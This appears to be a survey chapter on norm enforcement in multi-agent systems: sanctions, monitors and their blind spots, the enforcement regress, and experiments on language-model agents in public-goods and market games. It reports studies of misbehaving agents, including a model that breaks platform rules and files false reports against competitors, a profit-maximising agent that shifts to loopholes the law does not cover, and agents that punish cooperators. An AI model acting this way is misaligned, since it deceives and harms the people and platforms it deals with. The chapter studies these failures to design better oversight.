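In Nardin and colleagues' model, the Evaluator judges the case using two stores of information. De Jure holds the norms and the sanctions that may follow each violation. De Facto holds the violations observed so far, the sanctions agents applied, and what happened afterwards. The Evaluator may choose among several sanctions or waive them all. Human evaluators may not use this discretion as the rule-maker intended. Nardin and colleagues cite experiments in which people favoured deterrence when making rules but responded mainly to the harm done when sentencing an offender.

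**Choice of sanction.** Nardin and colleagues classify sanctions along six dimensions:

| Dimension | Options | Example after a late delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance or enablement | A fine punishes the seller, a month's suspension incapacitates it, and advice about couriers guides it |
| Issuer | Formal or informal | The platform issues a fine, or a buyer complains to other buyers |
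| Locus | Directed at others or at oneself | The platform fines the seller, or a buyer lowers its own trust in the seller |
| Mode | Direct or indirect | A fine takes money at once, while a bad rating works through later buyers |
| Polarity | Negative or positive | The late seller pays a fine, or a replacement seller that steps in gets a bonus |
| Discernibility | Noticeable or unnoticeable | The seller sees a fine but may not notice that a buyer has gone elsewhere |

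Enablement means giving an agent more opportunity to comply, for example by extending the trading hours of a broker that has performed well.

Making a sanction discernible to its target involves a trade-off. A buyer that quietly stops ordering avoids the retaliation that discouraged punishers in Nikiforakis's experiment, but a seller that doesn't know why its orders have fallen has no reason to deliver faster. Nardin and colleagues report simulations by Andrighetto and Villatoro in which a penalty promoted compliance better if the violator was also told which norm it had broken.

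**Execution and evaluation.** The Executor collects the fine, and the Controller checks whether it deters violations. Suppose a late delivery saves a seller 6 tokens, and the platform expects to fine 30% of late deliveries. A fine of 25 tokens would then cost a late seller 7.5 tokens on average, enough to deter lateness. If an audit finds 40 late deliveries in a month but only 8 fines, the average cost is only 5 tokens, so sellers gain by delivering late.

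The Legislator can now raise the fine above 30 tokens or pay for better detection. An automatic rule might lower the fine instead. Cardoso and Oliveira designed a central enforcer that raises the fine when violations exceed a threshold and lowers it when they fall below. If the threshold were 10 a month and the enforcer counted only the 8 violations it had detected, it would lower the fine. Mahmoud and colleagues found that similar adaptive penalties failed to stop violations when agents could see only part of what happened. They added reputation as a further source of information.

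The Legislator can also change what counts as a violation. If it decides that only a signed receipt counts as delivery, the existing fines apply to unsigned deliveries without any new enforcement mechanism. Grossi and colleagues treat this as a separate way of implementing a norm. It is quick, but whoever controls the definition can expose an agent to sanctions without changing the rules on punishment.

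### What a monitor can and cannot detect

Even a monitor that sees every event can't detect violations of every norm, because it sees only what has happened so far. Testerink analyses this using linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what always or eventually happens. A monitor can report a violation only if every possible continuation of events would break the norm, and compliance only if every continuation would satisfy it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

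| Norm | Can a monitor establish a violation? | Can it establish compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver this order within two days | Yes, at the deadline | Yes, on delivery |
| Deliver this order eventually | No | Yes, on delivery |
| Never ship counterfeit gloves | Yes, at the first counterfeit | No |
| Keep inspecting the stock from time to time, for ever | No | No |

A seller that has promised to deliver gloves "eventually" can always claim that they are on their way. A deadline makes the promise enforceable. For the stock-inspection norm, any finite record is consistent with both compliance and violation, so a monitor could never reach a verdict and running one would waste computing power. Testerink proves that a monitor that can no longer reach a verdict will never regain the ability to do so, which means the operator can safely switch it off.

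Real monitors also miss events. Dastani and colleagues call a monitor partial if it can't distinguish some histories. A courier's scan looks the same whether a box holds 10,000 pairs of gloves or 9,000, so a monitor that relies on scans can't detect a short delivery, no matter how it processes them. Some norms are impractical to check even with all the data, because the computation would take too long.

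A designer with a partial monitor can obtain more information, for instance by having the courier weigh each box. Dastani and colleagues also describe the alternative, which is to weaken the norm until the monitor can detect every violation. For example, the platform could require only a delivery scan within two days, but a seller could then comply by sending an empty box.

In very large systems, checking everything may take too many resources. Dastani and colleagues quote a proposal to settle for a known probability of detection, including its observation that this would affect the design of sanctions. Fines would have to be larger to make up for the violations that go undetected.

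Researchers have paid less attention to building monitors than to arguing that systems need them. In their 2018 survey, Dastani and colleagues found that the monitor was an abstract facility in most designs. Influential platforms, including AMELI, often had no concrete monitor.

### Splitting the work among local observers

Applying a norm may require information that no single observer has. Testerink gives the example of a motorway with a priority lane that only vehicles with permits may use when traffic is heavy. The operator of a stretch of road can see the traffic and the lane each vehicle is in, but a second body holds the permit database and a third issues fines. The operator asks the second body whether a vehicle has a permit and notifies the third if the vehicle has none.

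Testerink calls each of these bodies an institution and describes it by what it can observe and what it can change. Institutions have one kind of link for sharing facts and asking one another to act, and another for reporting violations. An institution can monitor a norm if its own observations and those it can get from its neighbours are enough to establish a violation. The network can enforce a set of norms if, for each norm, some institution can monitor it and either apply the sanction itself or report the violation to another institution that can.

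The same test works for the delivery norm. The payment processor records when the buyer paid, the courier records when the gloves arrived, and a fines office can charge the seller. If the processor can query the courier and notify the fines office, the three can enforce the norm together. But if a privacy rule stops the courier from sharing its records with the other two, none of them can establish that the delivery was late, even though together they hold all the facts. A designer can use this test to find such gaps before the system runs.

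The designer also has to decide how many institutions should watch for each violation. Testerink notes that assigning each norm to exactly one institution avoids duplicated work, while assigning it to at least two keeps enforcement going if one fails.

One way for local monitors to combine their observations is to pass formulas to one another, as in a method by Bauer and Falcone. All the monitors start with the same formula, and after every step each monitor rewrites it to leave only what remains to be checked. Suppose the formula is "the buyer pays now, and the gloves arrive now or later". Once the processor's monitor has observed the payment, it only remains to check whether the gloves arrived in that step or will arrive later. The processor's monitor sends this remaining formula to the courier's monitor, which can check it. Each monitor sends at most one message per step, but every monitor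 must be able to reach every other.

In Testerink's method, monitors forward their observations along any existing links that don't form a loop. The network detects a violation within the time an observation takes to cross it. If the courier reports to a regional office, which reports to the platform, and each step takes a day, the platform learns of a late delivery two days after the deadline. The delay is harmless if the seller has left a deposit, but a seller that can withdraw its money and leave within a day escapes the fine.

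With distributed monitoring, the system can also grow by adding monitors, part of it keeps working when one monitor fails, and nobody has to gather all the sensitive data in one place. Dastani and colleagues list the drawbacks: more communication, the effort of coordinating the monitors, and the need to keep their data consistent.

In Testerink's model, a designer gives norms to institutions that are separate from the agents they govern. The model therefore spreads enforcement among several institutions without giving it to the agents themselves. It doesn't solve the problem of agents changing their identity to escape fines. Testerink remarks that people rarely do this, but that the problem is more pressing in electronic markets.

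Using the traders themselves as monitors creates a different problem because, as Dastani and colleagues point out, an agent may have strategic reasons to report inaccurately. A courier that caused a delay, for example, would prefer to record the delivery as on time.

### Who makes the enforcer enforce?

Reliable monitoring is of little use if the enforcer ignores the reports. Grossi and colleagues analyse this as part of the "norm implementation problem", which is how to get agents to comply with a norm once a designer has chosen it. They start from a simple game in which an agent earns 1 by violating a norm and 0 by complying. Regimentation removes the option to violate. Their "perfect enforcement" keeps the option but automatically changes the payoffs so that complying earns more.

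In most systems, however, somebody has to apply the sanction. Grossi and colleagues therefore add a second player, the enforcer, whose duty is to punish violations and reward compliance. If the enforcer neglects this duty, it rewards violators and punishes agents that comply. With the agent's payoff first, the game becomes:

| | Enforcer does its duty | Enforcer neglects its duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent complies** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
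| **Agent violates** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The enforcer earns 1 by doing its duty, whatever the agent does. The agent can expect the enforcer to do its duty, so it complies. This is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player would gain by changing only its own choice.

The result depends on the enforcer's payoffs. If punishing took effort and neglect had no penalty, the enforcer would neglect its duty and the agent would violate the norm. Someone therefore has to reward diligent enforcers or penalise negligent ones, but that duty also needs enforcement, and so on. Grossi and colleagues conclude that this regress ends only if, at some level, the system regiments or automatically enforces every remaining norm. For instance, the platform could hold each seller's deposit in a program that deducts 25 tokens whenever the deadline passes without a delivery scan.

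Hobbes ended the same regress with a ruler whom nobody could judge. An automatic last step has no motives, but whoever wrote the program may be able to change it, and would then be in much the same position as Hobbes's ruler.

The regress can also end if enforcers control one another, provided they don't collude, according to an argument by Boella and van der Torre that Grossi and colleagues cite. Similarly, in Milgrom, North and Weingast's model of medieval trade, a merchant who fails to punish a cheat loses his own good standing. These arrangements work only if somebody can still punish the last enforcer later. The games that Grossi and colleagues study end after a fixed number of moves, so the last player faces no punishment unless the payoffs are automatic. Their conclusion is therefore strongest for short-lived systems and weaker for groups whose members expect to keep dealing with one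 another.

Automatic enforcement also removes discretion. Nardin and colleagues describe a design, MaNEA, in which enforcers must apply the penalty attached to each norm. This prevents them from neglecting their duty, but also from excusing a seller whose warehouse has flooded. A designer can preserve discretion by automating only the last level of enforcement. For example, a human or software judge could decide whether to fine the seller, while a program withholds the judge's fee if no decision arrives in time. This would ensure that the judge reaches a decision, but not that the decision is fair.

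Grossi and colleagues also propose a method between blocking an action and punishing it. The system allows the action and reverses it if the result is forbidden, as a database cancels an update that conflicts with another. The platform could treat each payment as provisional and return it if the gloves don't arrive within two days. No enforcer has to be willing to punish, although the buyer still loses two days.

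### Sanctions inside the agents' own programs

The delivery norm above is written in a language called NPL. Yan and colleagues extended it to create NPL(s), in which the rules for sanctions are separate from the norms. An agent can include these rules in its program and use them to decide how to respond to other agents.

One of Yan and colleagues' examples shows a short enforcement regress. An agent called alice has three seconds to complete a task. If it fails and there is no emergency, the program issues a fine of 20. A second norm multiplies the fine by 10 and gives another agent, bob, two seconds to collect the 200. If bob fails, another rule requires bob's removal from the system. NPL(s) only records that this sanction is due. Yan and colleagues assume that the environment carries it out, so the chain ends in an automatic step.

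NPL(s) has also been applied to the control software of a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yoghurt. One agent controls each valve, another supervises each filling station, and a third runs the plant. If a valve agent's record of filling bottles correctly falls too low, the station's agent tells it to adjust its flow estimate. After three violations in a row, the station's agent orders the valve to clean itself. After five, the plant's agent can stop sending orders to the station or call a human to repair it.

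These steps grow more severe, like Ostrom's graduated sanctions, but they mostly repair faults instead of deterring misconduct. When a clogged valve underfills a bottle, there is no incentive for a sanction to change. Yan and colleagues also assumed that every agent would carry out the sanctions assigned to it, and they left out the Controller and the Legislator. The case study therefore shows that a programmer can express sanctions this way, but not that self-interested agents would apply them.

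Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis drew more directly on Ostrom's work. In 2012 they expressed several of her principles in the event calculus, a logic that tracks how events change facts such as who is a member or who has a right to a share. In their simulations of agents pooling and sharing out a resource, the principles helped groups last longer and keep their members. The agents could choose their rules by vote, but members in official roles still had to apply them.

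### Officials or agents, one or many

Yan, Nardin and colleagues, in *A Unified View on Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish whether an organisation or the agents themselves manage the rules from whether a single component does each job or several share it. An organisation with many local offices is therefore decentralised, even if ordinary agents have no part in enforcement.

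The main designs divide the work as follows:

| Design | Making rules | Detecting violations | Judging and responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social laws | Central: the designer, in advance | Nobody | Nobody |
| AMELI | Central: the institution's designer | Distributed: one governor per agent | Distributed: each governor blocks forbidden messages |
| Law-governed interaction | Central: one common law | Distributed: one controller per agent | Distributed: each controller blocks or sanctions |
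| Testerink's institutions | Central: the designer | Distributed: local institutions share observations | Either: one institution or several |
| NPL(s) in the yoghurt plant | Central: the programmers | Distributed: supervising agents | Distributed: supervising agents |
| Pitt and colleagues' groups | Distributed: members vote | Central: members in official roles | Central: members in official roles |

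Most of these designs distribute detection but keep rule-making central, because if several judges each kept their own version of the delivery norm, sellers could break it without knowing which version applied. A single register of norms prevents this, although judges who share the same text can still reach different verdicts on the same facts.

Yan and colleagues note that a system with one component for each job regulates agents consistently, without its parts having to negotiate, but scales poorly. They also argue that neither an organisation on its own nor the agents on their own can regulate a complex system such as a smart city. The organisation can't foresee every situation without restricting the agents too much, and each agent sees too little of the whole. On the glove platform, a buyer and seller could settle a single late delivery under their own contract. But if the same seller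 was late with 50 buyers, the platform might be the only party able to see the pattern.

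## Do language-model agents punish, and do they heed punishment?

The agents in the yoghurt plant applied sanctions because their programmers gave them that job, and most of the designs above assume that violators respond to fines. We cannot assume that language models on an open platform will do either. Deterrence needs some agents that will punish at a loss to themselves, and others that change their conduct because they have been punished or expect to be. In experiments, models have shown one of these behaviours without the other.

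### Will agents pay to punish?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted the experiment in which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose between a group with punishment and one without. Seven agents using the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose a group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to the group's fund, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the members. Members of the group with punishment then received another 20 tokens, which they could spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token added 1 to the target's earnings if spent on a reward and removed 3 if spent on punishment. The prompts described the payoffs but set no goal. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so they could not single out a repeat offender.

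Six tokens' worth of punishment would have been enough to make free-riding unprofitable in this game. In a group of seven, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens loses only its own share of what they would have earned in the fund, which is 20 × 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 4.6, so it gains about 15.4 tokens by free-riding. If each of the other six agents spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18.

The researchers tested four ordinary models and several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer:

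| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the original experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
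| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The researchers defined free-riding as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The four ordinary models never did this, but the o1-mini agents did it 69% of the time, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. On its low and medium settings, o3-mini kept contributing around 10 tokens whatever the others did.

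Most of the ordinary models chose the group with sanctions almost every time, but they mainly gave rewards there. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the reverse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore doubt whether the models understand deterrence. Rewards do have an advantage, because they only move tokens between members, while each token spent on punishment costs the group 4. GPT-4o agents almost never punished and earned the most, about 48 tokens a round. GPT-4o-mini agents contributed slightly more, which would have raised their earnings from 40 tokens to about 49, but punishment reduced them to 41.

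These runs date from early 2025, and all of the models are now old. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports the same contrast across six games, with reasoning models cooperating less and enforcing norms less. The contrast may since have faded. In *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas with or without reasoning enabled. But players in a single-round game have no later rounds to consider, so this result is weak evidence about whether newer models would give up some of their own payoff to punish others.

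In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes let strategies evolve in a donor game, in which the recipient of a gift gains more than the giver gives up. Twelve agents running on the same model played for twelve rounds, each following a one-sentence strategy it had written. The half that earned more survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, giving increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and declined among GPT-4o agents. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, the Claude agents did so sparingly and ended somewhat better off, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished so much that they lost resources.

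Agents can learn to punish those who fail to punish, which is how the medieval merchants dealt with second-order free-riding. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which such a rule emerged. But a willingness to punish can support a bad norm as easily as a good one: when the prompts made agents very bold and vengeful, in two of the ten runs almost all of them cheated, and they punished anyone who punished cheating.

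### Does punishment change what agents do?

High contributions in a group with sanctions don't prove that the sanctions caused them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated their game with a punishment that removed 1 token instead of 3. If fear of punishment had kept the Llama agents contributing, they should have contributed less. Instead, their contributions went from 93.5% of their tokens to 94.0%, and the o1-mini agents' rose from 27% to 31%. Each variation ran only once. The agents' explanations also suggest that fear of punishment was not their main motive. Among the cooperative models, about 92% of the reasons given for contributing cited cooperation and only 14% mentioned avoiding punishment or retaliation, although a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choices.

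In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared agents directly with people, using the game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had run in 16 cities. Level-k theory ranks players by how many steps of other players' reasoning they anticipate. The agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

In the final round, people contributed 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it. The agents contributed less with punishment than without it at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The difference is partly because the agents free-rode less to begin with. When nobody can punish, people's contributions decline over the rounds, whereas the agents were still contributing between 8 and 16 tokens at the end. But the agents also had room to contribute more. The largest model contributed 8.0 tokens without punishment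 and 7.5 with it.

Badly aimed punishment accounts for some of this. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, as in the human groups with antisocial punishment. Revenge may explain that pattern among people, but it seems less likely here. These agents did not punish more after being punished, and at two of the three sizes they already targeted high contributors in the first round.

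The largest model aimed its punishment at low contributors, but contributions did not rise. Each token an agent withheld brought it about 0.25 more units of punishment. If those units are punishment points, which remove 3 tokens each, then an agent gained 0.6 tokens by withholding one and lost 0.75 to punishment. On that reading, the agents kept free-riding even though it left them worse off on average.

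Teo considers the results on targeting tentative, because they changed with the model's size and the wording of the prompt. The program that read the agents' replies also recorded any unreadable answer as no punishment, so the agents may have punished more than the data show. The models were also small and old. *Bias Cascade* (2026), which examines how well simulated people reproduce known experimental effects, describes a public goods game with the opposite result. Early punishment raised contributions, and they stayed higher without further punishment, much as they did in Gächter's 50-round experiment with people. The paper presents this game as an example of success, so it shows that punishment can work on a model but not how often it does.

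Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, tested threats rather than actual penalties. They had models play 10,000 people of different ages, incomes and backgrounds, each of whom chose once between two legal options and a crime. The crimes were shoplifting, assault in a bar and illegal sex work. In some versions, the prompt also described how the law treated offenders, at one of six levels of severity. When it described offenders as rarely getting into trouble, simulated crime rose sharply. At the fourth level and above, where serious consequences were likely, crime fell to zero in all three scenarios.

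The levels combine the chance of punishment (q) with its size (F), so the experiment can't show which of them produced what looks like strong deterrence. The model was also predicting how a person would behave, and none of the simulated people received a punishment.

The main results of Wang and colleagues on severity come from a Qwen 2.5 model, the same family that failed to respond to fines in Teo's game. The tasks differ in many ways, but how the model learns about consequences may be especially important. A model doesn't have to infer serious consequences if its prompt describes them as likely, whereas an agent that loses tokens in a game has to notice the loss, connect it with its own low contribution and expect it to happen again.

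In a second experiment by Wang and colleagues, a company agent told to maximise profit dealt with three workers over four simulated months. When lawmakers closed a loophole, for instance by raising a fine, the company recalculated its risk and moved to another exploitative practice that the law did not yet cover. The agent heeded penalties, but only for practices the law covered.

### Why a fine may not work on a language model

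Earlier learning agents responded to penalties more directly. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, so a penalty that lowers the reward makes the penalised action less likely. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes agents that foraged for berries and could punish one another for eating forbidden ones. A ban on a harmless berry helped them learn to enforce and obey the useful ban on a poisonous one. In 2020 simulations by Calvano and colleagues, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) settled on shared rules without enforcement, by inferring them from one another's behaviour, provided they had enough motivation to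 comply.

A fine does not normally change a language model's parameters, so it can affect the agent's next decision only through the text in its prompt. The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* saw only their own last five rounds, so a punishment in round 3 was no longer visible by round 9. An owner can also start a fresh copy with no history. A platform could remind each agent of its past fines, but the owner controls what else goes into the prompt.

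Deterrence also assumes that agents offend for gain. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, argue that the classical assumptions about rational agents do not hold for language models, whose behaviour comes from their training and prompts and can shift in unexpected ways. They trained a model on bad advice and insecure code, then gave it unrelated jobs such as marketing products on social media. They included the platform's rules in its prompts, with instructions to follow them. The model still broke the rules much more often than one trained on good advice and secure code, and in two of the three settings it filed many false reports against competitors. Both models faced the same payoffs, so incentives alone can't explain the difference.

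Agents sometimes fail to cooperate even when they gain nothing by it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* reports an experiment in which agents were told to help others and lost nothing by doing so. Across eight models, the more capable ones were not reliably more cooperative. Because such failures bring no gain for a penalty to outweigh, clearer instructions or a better model may help more than punishment.

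Finally, the penalty may not matter to the agent. A person who loses 20 tokens has less to spend, but a model has no needs, and a lower balance affects its behaviour only if its prompt or training makes the balance matter. Anagnou and Salge call anything an agent acts as if it cares about a "stake", and distinguish two sources. A developer can put a stake in the prompt, for example by telling an agent to maximise its earnings. A model can also have an "emulated stake" from training on human text and human feedback, which nobody deliberately chose. They give the example of a purchasing agent that is told to get a good deal but also tries to help the supplier's agent, so its prompt alone does not determine which it will put first.

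Threats could work on a model that has nothing to lose if it emulates having something at stake. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2026 experiment by Bito and colleagues, in which models voted in a simulated meeting after their peers argued for the other option. Five of the six models gave in more often under social pressure, for instance when the ballot carried their name or the vote would count in a performance review. In a survival simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, the prompt warned agents that they would die if their energy ran out. When a task required crossing a lethal zone, compliance fell to 33% in GPT-4o and several other models. Anagnou and Salge suggest that death has negative associations in the models' training text.

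A model may also respond to a sanction only by apologising and promising to improve. Anagnou and Salge therefore recommend measuring what agents do and ignoring what they say about it. If a harsher fine makes an agent apologise more but doesn't change its actions, the fine is not affecting anything that guides those actions.

Some remedies don't depend on the offender's response. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a single greedy outsider emptied a fishery shared by language-model agents within two or three rounds, despite social pressure. When a majority vote could immediately return the outsider's catch to the water, cooperation survived, with results 2.7 to 4.3 times better across four model families. Delaying the return or ejecting the outsider worked less well. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. Hyland-Wood and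 colleagues also found prevention more effective than punishment in their simulated town, as Ng and Shen had in their market.

### When do agents have a norm of their own?

Agents that keep to a rule might be doing so because the others enforce it, or because their training already inclined them to. A platform needs to know which, since only in the first case would the behaviour change if enforcement stopped. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests, none of which requires knowing what happens inside a model:

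1. **Regularity.** Does behaviour become more uniform across the group?
2. **Social maintenance.** Does the pattern disappear when agents lose the means to reward or punish one another?
3. **Multiple equilibria.** Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different patterns?

The third test excludes outcomes that the situation forces on every group. Driving on the left is a norm because driving on the right would work equally well. Competition keeps trading firms racing to build faster connections, but this is not a norm because it happens in every such market.

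Language models can pass all three tests. In an experiment by Ashery and colleagues, groups of 24 agents repeatedly chose names in random pairs, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each group settled on a shared name, and the name varied between runs. However, the experimenters had told the agents to maximise their points, so the result shows that models can sustain a norm when someone gives them an incentive, but not which norms they would form without one.

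By these standards, the contributions in Teo's game were not a norm maintained by punishment, because agents contributed slightly more when nobody could punish. The Llama agents' steady contributions under weaker punishment suggest something similar, though those agents could still reward one another. Anagnou and Salge call such behaviour an "emulated regularity" if agents learned it from human communities through training and have never enforced it themselves. The operator of a platform with such agents might credit fines for the order that training produced. The operator would discover the mistake when an owner changed an agent's prompt or model, order broke down, and the fines failed to restore it.

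### How much depends on the model and the game

These experiments may reveal more about particular models and games than about language models as a class. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which cooperation rates varied 48-fold across 25 models. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* reports that Qwen2.5-7B drifted towards free-riding in a game where Llama3-8B cooperated. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also reports large differences between three leading models. It found that when agents copied successful strategies, selfish strategies came to dominate larger groups.

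Wording and payoffs also matter. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described their game as a community project, the share of free-riding by o1-mini agents fell from 69% to 46%. When they gave each agent 10 tokens a round instead of 20, the same model contributed half of its tokens instead of about a quarter. They still concluded that the main contrast held, since Llama agents cooperated far more in every version.

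Models also differ in how much they calculate the consequences of their choices. Teo's largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as the theory of repeated games predicts, but in almost every case it contributed no less in a round it knew was the last. Teo concludes that it recognised the type of game without working through the consequences. Models in Affonso's benchmark did defect in the last round, so more capable models may be closer to the calculating agents of deterrence theory. They would then respond more to a well-designed fine, but would also be more likely to cheat whenever the expected fine is too small.

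This variation makes it hard to set penalties on an open platform. A fine that satisfies q × F > g is right for an agent that weighs its gains against its losses, but it may be unnecessary for one whose training already inclines it to comply, and useless against one that never connects the fine with its conduct. The platform usually can't see which model an agent runs on, and the owner can replace that model at any time. The platform can only check whether each agent's violations become rarer after a fine, and suspend or restrict the agent if they don't.

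## Is it better to block a violation than to punish it?

A fine deters only if somebody reports and proves the violation and the violator then changes its conduct, which language-model agents often fail to do. Blocking requires none of this, because it stops the forbidden action from taking effect. In recent experiments, it mostly did better than punishment, but the conditions were easy, with trustworthy software doing the blocking and forbidden acts that were simple to define.

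### Why block?

Escrow protects a buyer equally well from a seller that calculates its gains, one that has forgotten its last fine and one whose owner built it to cheat. The buyer doesn't have to file a report that might provoke retaliation. The size of the gain from cheating also matters less. A fine has to grow with that gain to satisfy q × F > g, and eventually exceeds everything the violator owns. Escrow that stops a seller from pocketing 10 tokens also stops it from pocketing 10,000, although a larger prize gives the seller more reason to attack the escrow software.

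Blocking also acts before the harm occurs. Yan and colleagues describe a sanction as encouraging an agent to comply in future, but that does not restore hospital records the agent has already destroyed. The case for blocking is strongest where a single violation does irreversible damage, because even a very good deterrent will leave some violations among thousands of agents.

### What blocking costs

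A designer can block only what they can specify in advance. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, make this point about AMELI, the system that places a governor between each agent and the others. AMELI accepts only permitted actions, as a chess program accepts only legal moves, so its designer must know every permitted action in every situation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues add that software can enforce a rule this way only if it can always decide whether an action breaks the rule. Software can check whether a seller has attached a safety certificate to a listing, but it can't reliably tell whether the description misleads buyers.

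Blocking also rules out justified exceptions. Suppose the platform refuses any shipment without a valid certificate, and a hospital runs out of gloves during an outbreak. A seller has sound gloves, but its certificate expired yesterday. If the platform relied on fines, the seller could ship the gloves and ask a judge to waive the penalty, but blocking keeps them in the warehouse. *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) argues that agents in open systems will meet situations that nobody foresaw, and should be able to break a rule when that better serves the values behind it.

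Bench-Capon and Modgil's argument assumes that agents can recognise a justified violation and will not invent one. They would have agents reason from a ranked set of values, and they accept that both the values and the ranking must be acceptable. On an open platform, traders cannot inspect the values of each other's agents. If a conscientious seller is free to break a rule to help a hospital, a dishonest seller is also free to ship bad gloves and claim an emergency.

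Checking every transaction can cost more than the violations it prevents. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service that stops people from delivering damaged parcels by making the courier wait while the recipient opens each one. If the wait costs 2 tokens and a damaged parcel costs the recipient 30, the check is worthwhile only if more than one parcel in 15 would otherwise be damaged. Restrictions can also make agents less useful. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite CaMeL, a defence that stops untrusted data from redirecting an agent. Agents solved 77% of test tasks with it and 84% without it.

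A less obvious drawback of blocking is that it removes evidence about whom to trust. In a live chess match, a player could make an illegal move that the referee misses, so a player who never does so gives the opponent some reason to trust them. Playing legally against a chess program gives no such reason, because the program rejects illegal moves. Similarly, a seller that has only ever traded through escrow has shown nothing about how it would behave without it. Blocking can also hide a bad rule. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a supervising program that monitors a running system and revises its norms if the system misses its objectives. If violations of a norm were blocked instead of punished, such a program could count the attempts but couldn't observe whether a violation would have done any harm.

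Finally, somebody has to control what gets blocked. A platform that can block a fraudulent listing can also block a competitor's honest one, and a seller that wins its appeal a week later has still lost the sale. In a fourth study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, central blocking failed when the organisation running it cheated.

### Eight ways to run a market

Ng and Shen compared prevention and punishment by running their market of 18 trading agents under eight arrangements, for 200 rounds each. Every agent used the model DeepSeek-V3 and was told in its prompt that its only goal was to maximise its own utility. The agents could always talk to one another, and each had a record of how its past partners had behaved. The researchers also added saboteurs programmed to cheat in every trade. Four joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight after round 150, when they made up 16 of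 the 34 agents.

The table shows what the average honest agent earned in total over each period:

| Arrangement | How it works | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, 47% saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Agents vote on a mediator's rules, then choose for each trade whether to use it; if both sides do, neither can cheat | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents see reputation scores, cut links to cheats and request links to better partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
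| Top-down governance | A regulator watches everyone and moves from warnings to fines to suspension | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents talk and can warn one another | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Two agents sign terms, and one that breaks them pays the other 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a score based on each agent's past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
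| Complaints court | A victim pays 1 to complain; a guilty agent pays 5 and the victim receives 3; an invalid complaint costs a further 2 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly peer sanctions | Any agent can anonymously spend 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Honest agents earned 29% more with mediation than with communication alone, and mediation was the only arrangement in which their earnings rose in every period. The mediator was a central institution, because one neutral party run by the simulation's software carried out the mediated trades. But agents chose its rules, paid no fee and could trade without it, and it never punished anyone. Its success supports having a common third party, but not Hobbes's claim that this party must be able to punish.

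Agents used the mediator for 58% of trades, and nobody cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that its availability deterred cheating even in direct trades, since an agent could always insist on using it. The mediator's task was also easy because both goods existed inside the simulation, so it could swap them at the same moment. It couldn't do that with gloves still in a warehouse.

The regulator came third. It intervened if, over the last five rounds, an agent had cheated in more than 40% of its trades, cheated the same partner three times or completed fewer than two trades. It also intervened if an agent's production stayed below half the normal level for three rounds in a row. Penalties rose from fines of 2, 4 and then 6 to a three-round suspension, and an agent moved back down the scale after two clean rounds. Honest agents earned the same with the regulator as without it before the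 saboteurs arrived, but 13% more with it by the last 50 rounds. No fine could deter the saboteurs, so any protection against them must have come from the suspensions, which are a temporary form of blocking. Letting agents choose their own partners worked at least as well, without any central punishment.

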